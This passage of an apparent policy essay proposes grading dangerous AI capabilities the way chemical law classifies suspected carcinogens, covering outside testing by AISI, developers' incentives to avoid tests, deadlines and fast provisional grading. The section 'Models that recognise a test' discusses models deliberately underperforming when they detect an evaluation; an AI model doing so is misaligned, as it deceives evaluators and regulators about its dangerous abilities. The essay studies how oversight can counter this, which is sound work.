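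Outside testing can be interrupted, and its coverage can be uneven. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident and resumed most testing only around the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A system of grades that relied on one government laboratory would therefore be fragile. The published Zero Energy results are also all for OpenAI models, though AISI expects to test other companies' models later. If those results triggered duties immediately, OpenAI would be at a disadvantage because its models were tested first. Requiring companies to give testers access would be fairer, as would giving comparable untested models a provisional grade.

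### The incentive not to test a suspected model

A developer whose model is graded "suspected" may prefer to keep that grade, like the maker of a Category 2 chemical who avoids a second animal study. Suppose the developer bears all the costs in the table, and a realistic simulation has a 30% chance of raising the grade to "presumed". If the simulation found nothing, the model would lose its grade. Staying at "suspected" costs 5, while testing has an expected cost of 0.3 × 80 = 24, plus the price of the test, so a developer that cares only about money will not run it.

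A deadline would reverse the incentive to avoid testing. If a suspected model automatically became "presumed" after, say, six months without an adequate test, avoiding the test would cost 80, while running it would have an expected cost of 24. Carcinogen law has no such deadline, which is one reason a suspicion about a chemical can last for decades.

The deadline would be unfair if no adequate test existed or if the developer could not access one. The regulator would have to say in advance which tests it would accept, and perhaps help small developers pay for them. It would also have to decide what counts as a negative result, because a developer could run a weak test just before the deadline.

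### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may perform worse than it could, which is one more reason to trust a reassuring result less than a worrying one. If GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a simulated network, the result shows that it has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the simulation.

The grading rules can reflect this difference. One good positive result could be enough to raise a grade, while lowering it might take several independent tests, including some run after the developer had trained the model to perform as well as it could. Evidence from real use would also help, since a model is less likely to underperform there. But if models became very good at recognising tests, no number of negative results would be enough to lower a grade. The regulator would then have to rely on cruder information, such as computing power or the grades of similar models,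 and accept that it would burden some harmless models.

In Mikeda's field the error goes the other way, because a system trained on human writing may seem conscious when it isn't. She gives more weight to agreement between different kinds of evidence, including evidence about how the system works inside. The same approach would help with dangerous abilities, because a model is less likely to distort a benchmark, a simulation and an examination of its internal workings in the same way.

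### Grades that arrive too late

A harmonised classification for a chemical takes roughly four to five years. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the next models exceeded that trend. Doubling every 4.7 months would make the tasks about 14 times as long in the 18 months that RAC has for a single opinion. AISI doesn't treat the trend as a forecast, but even if progress were much slower, a four-year procedure would be useless for a model that its developer will probably replace within a year.

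Self-classification, CLP's other route, is much faster. An AI developer could likewise publish a provisional grade with its reasons before release, and a public panel could confirm or change it within weeks. The duties would apply in the meantime, just as duties under the AI Act already apply while the Commission considers a provider's objections. This would give precautionary activation a legal form and tie it to a stated level of evidence.

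A panel that works this quickly will make mistakes, so developers would need a way to appeal. The panel would also have to show that it had considered every relevant factor, since the classification of titanium dioxide was annulled because of a gap in RAC's reasoning. A short decision that answers a fixed list of questions might be easier to defend than a long opinion written in a hurry.

The tests can also fall behind the models. According to Engadget, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Once every leading model solves the hardest range, a regulator can no longer tell which of them could also defeat a good security team. AISI has said it wants to add active defenders to its ranges. Until someone publishes such a test, the ability to defeat defenders, which matters most to well-protected organisations, will remain "not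 assessed".
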